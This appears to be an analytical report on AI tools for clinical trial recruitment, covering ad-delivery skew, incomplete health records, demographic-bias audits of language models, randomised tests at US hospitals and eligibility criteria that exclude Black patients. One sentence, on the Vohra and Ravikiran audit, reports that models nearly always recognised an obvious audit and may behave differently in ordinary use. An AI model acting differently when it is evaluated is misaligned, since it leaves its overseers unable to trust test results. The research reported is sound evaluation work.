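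Corpus and Koenecke identify three causes of skewed delivery: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond. As with the ranking of a thousand patients, the differences in response would remain even if the predictions were perfect. If men click more often, showing the notice equally to men and women will produce fewer clicks for the same money.

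An advertiser can correct for skew by running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. On Google, though, this leaves out users whose sex the company could not infer. Corpus and Koenecke note that these users are more likely to have little online activity, which is associated with low income. A recruiter could therefore balance the sexes but miss some low-income patients.

#### What studies of health recruitment can tell

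Research on recruiting through social media mostly compares the people who signed up with the general population. *The Effectiveness Of Social Media (Facebook) Compared With More Traditional Advertising Methods* reports that, in an earlier study by the same group, participants from social media were significantly younger than those from traditional media. Other studies that sought a broad range of ages also ended up with young samples. The explanation offered was that social media users were young, which was truer in the mid-2010s than it is now. Few studies had compared recruits from the two kinds of media.

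A young sample does not prove that the platform skewed delivery. Older people may not use the platform, may use it but never see the notice, or may see it and ignore it. *Performance, Cost-Effectiveness, and Representativeness of Facebook Recruitment to Suicide Prevention Research*, which describes an Australian survey, could not separate these explanations because its researchers had no data on the characteristics of the people who saw the advertisements. The recruiter should change the campaign's settings or budget if older people never saw the notice, but rewriting it or phoning people may work better if they saw it and weren't interested.

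Measuring delivery by race is even harder, because Meta, Facebook's owner, does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their notices. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) uses location as a substitute. The researchers build an audience that pairs each area with one race, such as Black users in one city and White users in another. Because Meta reports where people saw an advertisement, the researchers can then infer their race. Corpus and Koenecke summarise this line of work as finding that advertisements for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than White users.

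Few recruiters could manage this, and guessing race from other data is an unreliable substitute. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) gives an example in which a platform delivers one of two advertisements disproportionately to White users. The measured skew is 0.07 when calculated from users' true race, which is statistically significant. Using guessed race shrinks it to 0.02, which is not. A sponsor who relied on guessed race would wrongly conclude that delivery was fair.

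#### What Meta has changed

Meta now corrects some of the skew in who sees housing, job and credit advertisements, but by default it does not do so for medical research. The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022, and Meta agreed in a settlement to build the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with all the users eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar. The settlement put Meta under court oversight through 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Corpus and Koenecke report that other advertisers may opt in to the system, but that doing so raises their costs considerably and gives them little extra control.

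Even a recruiter who opted in might not get a representative audience, because the system is designed to match the mix of eligible users on Meta's platforms. A heart-failure trial needs the mix found among people with heart failure, who are older.

Other changes have restricted health advertising on privacy grounds. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned that Meta's ban on targeting people by health-related interests could make it harder for recruiters to find trial participants. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes further rules from January 2025 against targeting that relies on sensitive personal information. According to *2026 Health Advertising Policies on Social Media*, a guide by the marketing agency Accelerated Digital Media, health companies now also face partial or full limits on asking Meta to optimise for later steps such as appointment bookings.

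These rules protect patients, but they may also worsen the proxy. A recruiter who cannot ask the platform to find people likely to book a screening visit may have to ask for clicks, which are a weaker sign of who will enrol. A recruiter who cannot target people interested in heart disease has to advertise more broadly, which leaves the platform more control over who sees the ad. These accounts include no measurements of either effect yet, and broader targeting could also reach patients whom the old interest categories missed.

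### Patients with thin records

Once a hospital is taking part, matching software can search all its patients' records, but it can use only what those records contain. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer notes, and someone who attends several hospitals or clinics, like Ruth, has a history scattered among them. Many cancer trials require a particular mutation, and the software can't match a patient to those trials if nobody has tested the tumour. Software built and tested in English may also fail on notes in Spanish.

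Small differences in how complete patients' records are can cause large differences in sensitivity. Suppose a trial has ten criteria, each of which software can confirm only if the record contains a particular fact, and that facts go missing independently. If each fact is present 99% of the time, about 90% of eligible patients will have all ten. If each is present 95% of the time, only about 60% will. If a hospital had 100 eligible patients in each of two such groups, the software would list about 90 from the first and 60 from the second. The match rate would be 100% for both groups, so it would not reveal that about 50 eligible patients were missing.

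Missing facts can also put ineligible patients on the list. A protocol may exclude people with kidney disease, but a patient's record may not mention their kidneys. If the software assumes that an unrecorded disease is absent, it will flag that patient, who may then fail screening after giving up a day for tests. Incomplete records can therefore lead software to miss patients when it checks inclusion criteria, and exclusion criteria can lead to wasted visits. How often each happens depends on how the developer handles missing information. TrialGPT's "not enough information" label lets staff look for the missing fact if they have time.

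Pooled results from Yin and colleagues suggest that finding patients in records is one of the harder tasks. Systems that searched for groups of possible participants had a sensitivity of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.84), compared with 0.91 for systems that screened individual patients. On average, the search tools missed about three in ten eligible patients. These averages are only rough guides because the studies varied so much, and the averages don't show whether the missed patients came disproportionately from particular groups.

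One matcher in the review, FairPM, does address that question. Its developers measured demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that a system matches, and equal opportunity, which compares the share of eligible people in each group that it matches (sensitivity by group). Yin and colleagues report that FairPM greatly reduced the differences by race and gender on both measures, with slightly lower accuracy. The original matcher must therefore have treated the groups differently, but it is unclear from this result whether incomplete records were the cause.

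Such checks are unusual. Only 14% of the 121 studies addressed bias according to the review's results, though its discussion section gives the figure as 16.8%, or 21 studies.

The test data also make the problem hard to see. Many of the records in the language-model studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed were synthetic, simplified or abridged, and a made-up summary usually contains everything needed to decide whether a patient is eligible. Only two of the studies drew on ongoing randomised trials. When developers trained their own models, they often took the correct answers from past enrolments, which can be skewed. Morrison and colleagues call on developers to test performance across diverse groups of patients.

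The gap between test data and real records is probably widest in poorer countries. Ahmed (2026), in *Large language models for clinical trials in the Global South*, notes that the high accuracy in published studies comes from clean, structured data in rich countries. Clinics elsewhere may keep paper files or very incomplete electronic ones, and Ahmed calls accurate matching there hypothetical for now. But Ahmed argues that language models could be especially useful in these clinics, because they can read scanned letters and informal notes that older software could not use.

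That argument applies in rich countries too. A coordinator works from the same thin records as the software but has time to read far fewer of them. Morrison and colleagues suggest that screening every patient for many trials could help the older, rural and minority patients whom cancer trials often miss. A matcher that finds 60% of the eligible patients in a group may still find more of them than a coordinator who never opens most of their charts. Live tests of the tools are needed to show which effect is larger.

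### Does a patient's race or income change the answer?

A language model could also treat two patients differently even when their records are equally complete. The writing it learned from includes stereotypes, so it might give weight to a patient's race or poverty when neither is relevant to eligibility. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the description of the patient.

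In *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024) added a race, a sex or a social detail, such as homelessness or disability, to patient notes and had models rank trials for each patient. They scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which is 100% when the most relevant trials fill the top ten places in the ideal order and falls as relevant trials move down or out of the top ten. The table gives the scores before the researchers applied their remedy, a training method called EquityGuard.

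| Model | Nothing added | Race added, lowest to highest | Social detail added, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.4% | 71.0% (White and two others) to 74.1% (African American) | 70.3% (unemployed) to 85.7% (LGBT+) |
| LLaMA3 8B | 68.8% | 67.7% (Native American) to 72.6% (Asian) | 57.4% (LGBT+) to 83.4% (unemployed) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 69.5% | 68.1% (Native American) to 72.8% (Asian) | 50.4% (disabled) to 73.4% (low income) |

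The differences by race were fairly small and did not follow the expected pattern. GPT-4 ranked trials slightly better for patients described as Black or Hispanic than for patients with no stated race. Scores also depended on the exact wording, with LLaMA3 scoring 72.6% for "Asian", 69.2% for "East Asian" and 68.9% for "South Asian". These labels overlap, yet their scores differ by more than three points, which is most of the 4.9-point spread across all races. Much of that spread may therefore reflect wording and chance rather than a consistent bias for or against any group.

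Social details changed the scores much more, but the direction of the change varied by model. The score for patients described as disabled was 79.1% with LLaMA3 and 50.4% with Mistral. Among the social groups, patients described as LGBT+ had the highest score with GPT-4 and the lowest with LLaMA3. A hospital could not have used one model's results to predict which patients another model would work poorly for.

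The remedy, EquityGuard, also had mixed results. It narrowed the range of LLaMA3's scores across races to between 69.9% and 70.6%, and raised the score for low-income patients from 81.3% to 89.8%. Ji and colleagues present the method as improving fairness overall, and by their summary measures it did, but the score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. More recent audits have tested newer models on medical tasks other than trial matching. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, cases of patients in pain and varied each patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by using a name that suggested them.

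In the larger of Young and Matthews's two experiments, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they applied the correction within each model separately, a few differences survived, and these favoured Black patients. The models differed far more from one another. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. For pain ratings, the experiments ruled out racial differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. They were less conclusive about opioid decisions, where the smaller experiment could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

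Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a similar result in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, with applications that differed only in the person's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. They also planted artificial disparities of known size, and the measured effects tracked those sizes, so the method could detect bias. However, the models favoured candidates who came first in a list, by as much as any demographic effect in the study. If matchers do the same, a patient's place in an alphabetical list could matter as much as their race. The null result calls for caution because the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit as an audit, and may behave differently in ordinary use.

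A third audit appears to point the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a sentence stating race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. But the added sentence could also give the patient's age as 45, even in a question about a newborn, so some changes may have been sensible reactions to a confusing case. Models also change their answers when the question stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a test of six models in which this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs. The tasks were different, but 20.3% is within that range, and auditors need to measure the random changes before attributing the rest to race or sex.

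Together, the newer audits give some reason to doubt that a current model would reject a patient because the notes mention their race, but they are less reassuring about social circumstances. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Trial protocols sometimes exclude people for substance use or psychiatric illness, so a matcher will often have to consider these details, and an auditor would have to separate proper use of the criteria from prejudice.

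All of these tests isolate the effect of a label by holding the rest of the record constant, so they cannot detect unequal record-keeping. An auditor could repeatedly change Ruth's stated race and find no difference, even though the matcher missed her every time because her ejection fraction was in another clinic's letter.

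## What happened to enrolment when the tools were tested on real patients?

Few researchers have checked whether recruitment software changes how many people enrol, and even fewer have checked who enrols. Qian notes that almost all evaluations of language-model matchers took place in controlled settings. For screening tools, Yin and colleagues pooled scores such as sensitivity and specificity, but a tool can be accurate without increasing a hospital's enrolment.

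Three US hospital groups have published results from live recruitment. At Mass General Brigham, a randomised trial found that AI nearly doubled enrolment. A much larger randomised trial at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute found almost no change in enrolment. Cleveland Clinic, which had no randomised comparison, identified a more racially mixed set of candidates but filled its places before it could see how many of them would join.

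### More charts in the same hours

COPILOT-HF is a trial of ways to get people with heart failure onto established drugs for the condition. While recruiting for it, Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, ran a second trial, MAPS-LLM, to compare two ways of screening patients. According to CenterWatch's copy of the MAPS-LLM registration, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*, a database search first identified people who might qualify. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,242 of them to screening with AI and 2,234 to screening by staff alone.

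In the AI group, RECTIFIER, the retrieval-based matcher described earlier, checked patients' notes against 13 criteria, and staff briefly reviewed the charts it had passed. In the other group, staff read the charts themselves. Staff spent the same number of screening hours on each group every week, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, a set of slides by Blood, one of the trial's senior authors. Callers then phoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them.

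Screening with AI found 458 eligible patients, of whom 35 enrolled, while staff alone found 284, of whom 19 enrolled (Mass General Brigham, *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*). HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025), which summarises the research letter in *JAMA*, gives the same results as percentages: 20.4% of the AI group were found eligible against 12.7% of the staff-only group, and 1.6% enrolled against 0.9%. Allowing for time, the AI group had 1.78 times the rate of eligibility decisions and 1.79 times the rate of enrolment. With only 54 enrolments in total, the size of the gain is uncertain, and the counts are consistent with anything from an increase of about 5% to a tripling.

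Both eligibility percentages divide by everyone in the group (458 ÷ 2,242 with RECTIFIER and 284 ÷ 2,234 by hand), which would include people whose charts nobody had opened by the end. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that RECTIFIER was better at recognising eligible patients. Blood's slides also give eligibility rates for different kinds of patient, and these are similar for the two methods. Among men the rate was 21.6% by hand and 21.4% with AI, and among women it was 21.7% and 20.7%. If about 22% of both men and women in the manual group were eligible, the rate for the whole group could not be 12.7%, so the two sets of figures must have different denominators.

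The slides omit the denominators for these subgroups, but some can be worked out. The manual group included 21 Asian patients, and the only way to get the reported 27.3% from 21 people or fewer is 3 out of 11. The AI group included 18 Asian patients, and its 23.5% has to be 4 out of 17. When the trial ended, staff working by hand appear to have screened about half of the Asian patients in their group, while the AI group had screened nearly all of its own. The estimates in the second row below apply the subgroup rates to the whole trial.

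| | Staff alone | With RECTIFIER |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,234 | 2,242 |
| Charts screened (estimate) | about 1,300 | about 2,100–2,200 |
| Found eligible | 284 | 458 |
| Enrolled | 19 | 35 |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 6.7% | 7.6% |

On these estimates, nearly all of the gain came from screening more charts in the same hours. Under both methods, roughly one chart in five belonged to an eligible patient, and the share of eligible patients who went on to enrol was similar. An earlier study of RECTIFIER's accuracy is consistent with this. McKnight's Senior Living reports that RECTIFIER's sensitivity was 92.3%, compared with 90.1% for staff, so both missed about the same share of eligible patients in the charts they read. RECTIFIER was clearly better at ruling out ineligible patients, with a specificity of 93.9%, compared with 83.6% for staff.

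The AI group could not have gained much more from speed, because it had almost reached the end of its list. Given enough hours, staff would probably have found about 480 eligible patients in their own list, slightly more than the AI group found. Ozan Unlu, the trial's lead author, said that AI could almost halve the time it takes to complete enrolment. That would be true only if chart reading causes the delay and many charts remain unread.

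#### Who the faster screening reached

A computer had divided the patients at random, so screening further down the list should bring in more people of every kind in about the same proportions. The same thing happened in the thousand-patient example when staff had time to approach 600 people in random order instead of 400.

The results fit that expectation, but the number of participants is too small to confirm it. Mass General Brigham reports no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the people enrolled by the two methods. But only 5.6% of the pool was Black, so one would expect about three Black participants among the 54, and a test on numbers that small would detect only an extreme difference.

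Screening by hand found 9.4% of Hispanic patients eligible, and screening with AI found 18.3%. The counts were probably 5 of 53 and 22 of 120, judging from the percentages and the reported p-value of 0.137. Chance could easily explain the difference in rates, but the difference in counts still matters to the patients, because about 17 more Hispanic people had the opportunity to hear about the trial. Black patients had lower eligibility rates than White patients under both methods (14.3% against 21.6% by hand, and 17.1% against 22.4% with AI), but these groups are also small.

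Blood concludes that tools like RECTIFIER can promote equitable recruitment. The trial supports a weaker claim, that the software sped up screening without visibly narrowing the mix of patients. It could not test whether the pool was fair, because both arms came from the same database search. That pool was 88.2% White, and only 8.9% lived in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods in the state rankings. Patients had to speak English or Spanish, which excluded anyone who spoke only Portuguese. They also needed a visit to the hospital group and a measured ejection fraction within the past 24 months. Ruth, whose measurement is recorded in a letter from another clinic, might have been excluded at this step, before a language model had read any of her notes.

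COPILOT-HF offered help with established drugs, and more than nine in ten eligible patients still did not enrol. Finding patients faster may raise enrolment by less in a trial of an unproven drug with a placebo group and repeated hospital visits, because taking part is more demanding.

The people who ran MAPS-LLM also had a stake in the result. The Accelerator for Clinical Transformation, the Mass General Brigham unit that developed RECTIFIER, paid for the trial. Unlu, Blood and another senior author, Samuel Aronson, own shares in a company called AIwithCare. Blood is its co-founder and chief executive, according to HCPLive's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in HCM Registry Data Extraction*, and lists a pending patent on using retrieval with medical data. Random assignment and callers who did not know the method both protect against bias, but more for enrolment than for eligibility, since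 staff who checked RECTIFIER's answers must have known they were using it. Those staff could have been more lenient, but that would probably have lowered the share of eligible patients who enrolled, and the share was slightly higher in the AI group.

### A good forecast that changed nothing

Dana-Farber, a cancer hospital in Boston, already had an open-source program called MatchMiner that matched patients with trials by the mutations in their tumours. But a match is of little use while a patient's current treatment is working, and doctors record whether a cancer is growing in the free text of scan reports. The hospital's researchers therefore built AI models that read each new report and estimated how likely it was that the cancer had progressed and that the patient would start a new treatment within 30 days. When both likelihoods were high, the patient's oncologist received an email listing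 the matching trials.

Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, tested the emails on 20,707 adults whose tumours the hospital had sequenced. They randomly assigned 13,802 to the email group and 6,905 to a control group, whose oncologists received no emails. The test ran from January 2023 to June 2024.

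In the email group, 2.20% of patients (about 304 people) enrolled in a treatment trial, compared with 2.03% (about 140 people) in the control group. The difference was 0.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.58). At the top of that range, the emails would have raised enrolment by more than a quarter, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a doubling.

Most patients never triggered an email, which would dilute any effect in the full group. Mazor and colleagues therefore also looked at the 2,127 patients whom the models had flagged as ready for a trial at least once. If the emails had much effect, it should have been visible among these patients, but 18.05% enrolled in the email group and 18.50% in the control group.

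The forecasts of new treatment were themselves good, scoring 0.85 during the trial on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. New treatment followed 9.5% of all scan reports but 35% of those the system flagged. The system missed about half of the treatment changes, partly because doctors change treatment for reasons that don't appear on a scan. In 83% of their survey replies, oncologists said the patient was likely to change treatment soon or had just done so, but they replied to only 12% of the emails.

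Predicting treatment change is an intermediate step towards enrolment. An email produces an enrolment only if the oncologist does not already know about the trial, the trial has a free place, and the patient meets the other criteria and agrees to join. The models predicted only the timing. Mazor and colleagues suspect that many oncologists at a specialist centre already knew the trials in their field, and note that busy doctors may have little time for another notification. They think the emails might do more for doctors in community practice, who are less likely to know which trials are open.

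For half of the email group, a research assistant read the patient's records before each email and held back 269 of 1,158 emails. Only 46 of those were mistakes by the AI. In another 172 cases, the models had correctly identified a patient who needed a new treatment, but the patient had uncontrolled brain metastases or no measurable tumour. These conditions rule people out of most trials, but checking for them was not part of the models' task. Even so, this vetting did not raise enrolment either.

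One result suggests a small effect. Among the 2,036 patients who started a new drug treatment during the study, 27.5% of the email group consented to a trial, compared with 23.3% of the control group (P = .04). Enrolment differed less, at 22.7% against 20.1% (P = .19). The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so the difference in consent may be due to chance. If it is real, some of the extra people who consented went through screening but never enrolled, and a sponsor that counted consent forms would still have recorded a success.

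Much of the contrast with MAPS-LLM probably comes from what happened after the software finished. At Mass General Brigham, where staff had lacked time to read charts, someone phoned the eligible patients. At Dana-Farber, the next step depended on a busy oncologist. The trials also differed in disease and in what they offered patients, so this explanation is only plausible.

Dana-Farber's results provide little evidence about representativeness. About 86% of the patients were White, 3% were Black and 3% were Hispanic, and all had already had a tumour sequenced at a major academic centre. Mazor and colleagues used race and ethnicity to show that the groups were balanced at the start, but did not report who enrolled. The team was testing its own tools, which makes a negative result more convincing. It registered the trial only afterwards, at the journal's request, which makes it easier to choose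 a favourable outcome, but there is no sign of that here.

### A different group of candidates in Cleveland

Cleveland Clinic's test is the strongest sign so far that AI can find patients whom trials usually miss. The hospital was recruiting for a phase III trial of a drug for transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle and stiffens it. After three months of ordinary recruitment, ten patients had consented. The hospital then started using Synapsis AI, a language-model system from Dyania Health.

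In one week, the system reviewed 1,476 patients and flagged 46. Clinicians confirmed 30 of them as matches, including 29 whom routine screening had missed. According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026), 36.6% of these 30 patients were Black, compared with 7.1% of those found by routine screening. 60% already had a connection with a heart failure specialist, compared with 92.8% of those found by routine screening.

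The announcement gives percentages without counts. The first percentage must be 11 of 30. The figures for the routine group fit 1 Black patient out of 14, with 13 connected to a specialist. They also fit 2 Black patients out of 28, with 26 connected, but 14 seems more likely because only ten people had consented by then. With 14 patients, one more Black patient would have doubled the routine group's share to 14%. A standard test for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.07 for 11 of 30 against 1 of 14, so the difference is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

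*AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (Borfitz, 2026) offers a plausible reason for this, though. Trejeeve Martyn, the study's lead investigator, explained in an interview that doctors usually enrol the patients they happen to see at the central hospitals where research takes place. The software could search records from the whole hospital network, including sites in Florida and some 250 outpatient centres. It therefore changed which patients were considered, whereas RECTIFIER sped up screening within a pool that a database search had already fixed.

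Who joins matters especially for this disease because a gene variant that causes an inherited form of it is more common among Black Americans, and Martyn said that trials often enrol too few carriers. The 36.6% figure alone does not show whether the candidates were representative, which also depends on what share of the hospital's patients with the disease are Black.

The 30 patients were also candidates, and only seven of them enrolled. Those seven brought the hospital's total to 17, one more than it had agreed to recruit, so recruitment stopped. Cleveland Clinic has not reported the race of those seven, and the figure of 36.6% would still be correct if all of them were White. Martyn told Borfitz that the team could not work out how many of the 30 it might have recruited. Up to 23 confirmed matches had no chance to join because the site was full, and who got in may have depended on whom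 staff reached first.

The speed comparison has similar problems. Cleveland Clinic describes seven enrolments in six days with AI, against ten in 90 days by the usual route. That is roughly ten times as fast. However, Martyn described the six days as the time the system took to screen in 30 patients, and said it depended on how many computer chips the team used. The software could also search the backlog of known patients all at once, while ordinary recruitment relied on people coming to appointments over three months. After that first search, only new patients would be left to screen, and the software's rate would fall.

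In the same study, the system correctly answered 96.2% of 7,700 questions about 100 randomly chosen patients. Cleveland Clinic also reports a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 198 of 200 patients whom the system excluded were truly ineligible. A tool with that rate can still miss many eligible patients if it excludes enough people, and this one excluded about 1,430. If the 200 were typical of them, the system found 30 eligible patients and missed about 14, roughly a third of those it should have found. That is a sensitivity of around 68%, though the estimate is very rough because it is based on only two errors.

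Even a tool with that sensitivity may find far more eligible patients than staff do. In a second stage of the San Antonio study, Syed and colleagues compared their rebuilt TrialGPT with manual screening on 55 patients. Of the 11 who were eligible, the software found nine and staff found four. That test used existing records and did not follow anyone to enrolment. Staff did much better in the earlier RECTIFIER study, where they found about 90% of eligible patients, so a hospital's gain must depend heavily on how well its staff already searched.

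Cleveland Clinic has invested in Dyania and says it may benefit financially if the technology sells. There are early signs that the result is repeatable. The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment* describes the same software in a trial for polycythaemia vera, a blood cancer, where it led to more screening and more enrolment than standard methods. A randomised comparison that followed candidates of each race to enrolment would be much more persuasive than another before-and-after account.

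### Better answers, but no time saved

The fourth test, *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency...* (Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026), was a randomised trial that measured accuracy. Trained research staff reviewed the charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, either alone or with a language model's help. The charts were old, so nobody contacted the patients.

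Staff with AI were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for staff alone, according to the paper's abstract. Other summaries, including a post by the oncologist Ahmet Dirican, give 76.1% and 71.5%. Either way, the gain is about five percentage points. It was largest for tumour markers, cancer stage and response to treatment. Staff took 37.4 minutes per chart with AI and 37.8 minutes without it.

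The cancer trial may have shown no time saving, unlike MAPS-LLM, because it used AI differently. In MAPS-LLM, RECTIFIER screened charts first, and staff briefly reviewed the ones it passed. In the cancer trial, staff still extracted the information themselves, with the model's answers to help them. Staff who have to check every answer against the chart may save no time.

Dirican reports that the model alone was 59.9% accurate, well below staff, so its answers were worth checking. Staff and the model together therefore did better than either alone, which Qian reports happens less often than people expect in studies of doctors working with AI. Parikh and colleagues found that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong, limited performance in some areas. The trial had produced interim results by 2024, so the model is now old, and a current one would probably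 be more accurate alone. A more accurate model would not remove automation bias, since people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

The software came from Mendel AI. A disclosure published by ASCO, the American Society of Clinical Oncology, lists Parikh as owning stock in the company, advising it and receiving its research funding. Clinical Trials Arena reported that when Mendel announced the interim results in 2024, it described prescreening with AI as more accurate and quicker. The final analysis did not show that it was quicker.

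Publicity for the trial also went beyond what the trial measured. One of the universities involved titled its announcement *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. More accurate prescreening may well have that effect, but the trial measured correct answers about past patients. Dana-Farber's experience is a reason to wait for enrolment figures.

### How large a test of the mix would need to be

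Few patients enrol, which makes the make-up of those who do very hard to measure. Suppose 5% of participants are Black when recruited without the software and 10% are when recruited with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 435 participants in each group. MAPS-LLM enrolled 35 with the software and 19 without it. At those rates, a trial would need to start with about 28,000 patients in the software group and 51,000 in the other to enrol enough participants.

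It is much easier to measure who is found eligible than who enrols. MAPS-LLM had 742 eligible patients, enough to detect a doubling of that kind fairly reliably. This helps explain why the clearest findings about race, such as those from Cleveland, concern candidates. But a group's share can rise at prescreening and fall again at the phone call, the consent discussion or the medical tests, so researchers need to publish the numbers at each step. Hospitals could then pool their results, even if each enrols only a handful of people.

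All four tests also began with people who already had records at a large US hospital group, so they provide no evidence on whether software that ranks sites or targets advertisements changes who enrols. None of them reported whether the people recruited with AI understood the trial as well, or stayed in it as long, as those recruited without it.

### Where the 65% figure comes from

*Artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Olawade, Fidelis and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger claim in its abstract, which states that AI recruitment tools "improved enrollment rates by 65%". The article is a narrative review and does not pool any results on enrolment. Readers could still take the figure for an average over many studies, because the article describes a systematic search and evidence from more than 127 of them.

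The article concludes that recruitment tools improve enrolment rates by "up to 65%". The only support in its body is one sentence, which says that a partnership between the drug company Novartis and IBM Watson, an earlier AI product, achieved 65% faster enrolment. The conclusion extends this result from one project to recruitment tools in general and restates faster enrolment as a higher enrolment rate.

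The sentence about Novartis gives no number of patients, comparison group or dates. For it, the review cites *The inevitable application of big data to health care*, whose title suggests a general commentary rather than a report of a recruitment project. For the claim that the Watson system processed 2.5 million patient records, the review cites a conference abstract about OncoSolver, a different matching tool. Saram Consulting also looked for the origin of the 65% figure and found no primary source (*Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing*, 2026).

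Saram Consulting, by contrast, understates the evidence when it lists no prospective evidence of better outcomes, because MAPS-LLM provides some. Its increase from 19 participants to 35 is 84%, which is larger than the unsourced figure. Unlike that figure, it has a known method, a control group and a margin of error, though the margin is wide enough to include almost no benefit.

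## Whom do the eligibility rules exclude, however well they are applied?

A matcher with complete records and no errors would flag every eligible patient and nobody else, so its sensitivity and match rate would both be 100%. It would still leave out everyone the protocol excludes, so if the eligibility criteria exclude one group more often than another, its list would reproduce that difference in full.

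Riner, Girma and colleagues (2022), in *Eligibility Criteria Perpetuate Disparities in Enrollment and Participation of Black Patients*, applied criteria common to phase II and III pancreatic cancer trials to the records of patients seen at one US cancer centre between 2010 and 2019. The criteria ruled out 42.4% of 287 Black patients and 33.2% of 349 White patients. A matcher that applied these criteria without error would have listed about 165 Black and 233 White patients, reducing the Black share from 45% of the two groups combined to 41% of those listed.

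### Who fails the usual criteria

Several criteria contributed to the gap, and one worked in the opposite direction.

| Reason for exclusion | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low albumin (a blood protein) | 14.1% | 7.9% |
| Hepatitis C | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| HIV | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Hepatitis B | 1.7% | 0% |
| Earlier cancer treatment | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| Any of the usual criteria | 42.4% | 33.2% |
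| Any of the revised criteria | 26.8% | 24.8% |

For the last row, the researchers dropped the exclusions for HIV, hepatitis, diabetes, previous cancer and recent heart stents, and loosened the kidney limit. The remaining gap of two points could easily be chance. The perfect matcher's list would grow by about 19%, and its Black share would rise to about 44%. Riner and colleagues suggest that such changes need not compromise safety. However, they only counted eligible patients, and had no data on how the newly eligible ones would have fared on a trial drug.

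A criterion with a large relative gap between groups may affect few people. *Call to action*, a commentary on pancreatic cancer trials, estimates that admitting people with HIV would open those trials to about 54 patients in the United States, 26 of them Black. Chronic kidney disease affects 37 million Americans, and Black people are three times as likely to have it. Even so, the kidney criterion produced no statistically significant difference in Riner and colleagues' data. Black patients had 1.95 times the odds of failing it, but the confidence interval, 0.87 to 4.38, is compatible with a large gap or none.

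The choice of kidney test can also affect who is excluded. Many protocols set a limit on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Black patients tend to have higher creatinine levels, and Riner and colleagues note that body composition may be part of the reason, so a fixed limit could exclude some people whose kidneys work well enough. Limits on white blood cell counts raise a similar problem, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses in *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria: Laboratory Values* (2026). Many African Americans have an inherited blood type called Duffy null, which lowers the count of one kind of white cell without raising the risk of infection.

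Healthy people can also fail laboratory criteria. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a test to include 95% of results from healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. If a protocol required normal results on ten independent tests, about 40% of healthy people would fail at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice, test results are correlated and many protocols allow wider limits, which lowers that share, but people with cancer have abnormal results far more often than healthy people.

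A larger study, *How exclusion criteria can hinder eligibility for lung cancer studies* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2026), checked 4,096 lung cancer patients' diagnoses of other illnesses at one hospital against the exclusion criteria of 1,134 US trials. The criteria excluded the patient in about 36% of patient-trial pairings for White patients, about 47% for Black patients and about 50% for Asian American and Pacific Islander patients. The rates for the latter two groups were about 1.3 and 1.4 times the rate for White patients. The paper describes these groups as 1.6 and 1.8 times "more likely" to be excluded because it reports ratios of odds.

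The size of these gaps is uncertain. The confidence interval for Black patients runs from 1.01 to 2.48, which seems inconsistent with the paper's p-values below 0.001. The hospital had only 132 Black and 72 Hispanic patients with lung cancer, and the Hispanic group was too small to detect a difference of less than about 16 points. Matching by diagnosis may also overstate exclusions, since a protocol that bars uncontrolled high blood pressure would admit someone whose blood pressure is under control. But Kim and colleagues left out laboratory limits, which would exclude more people.

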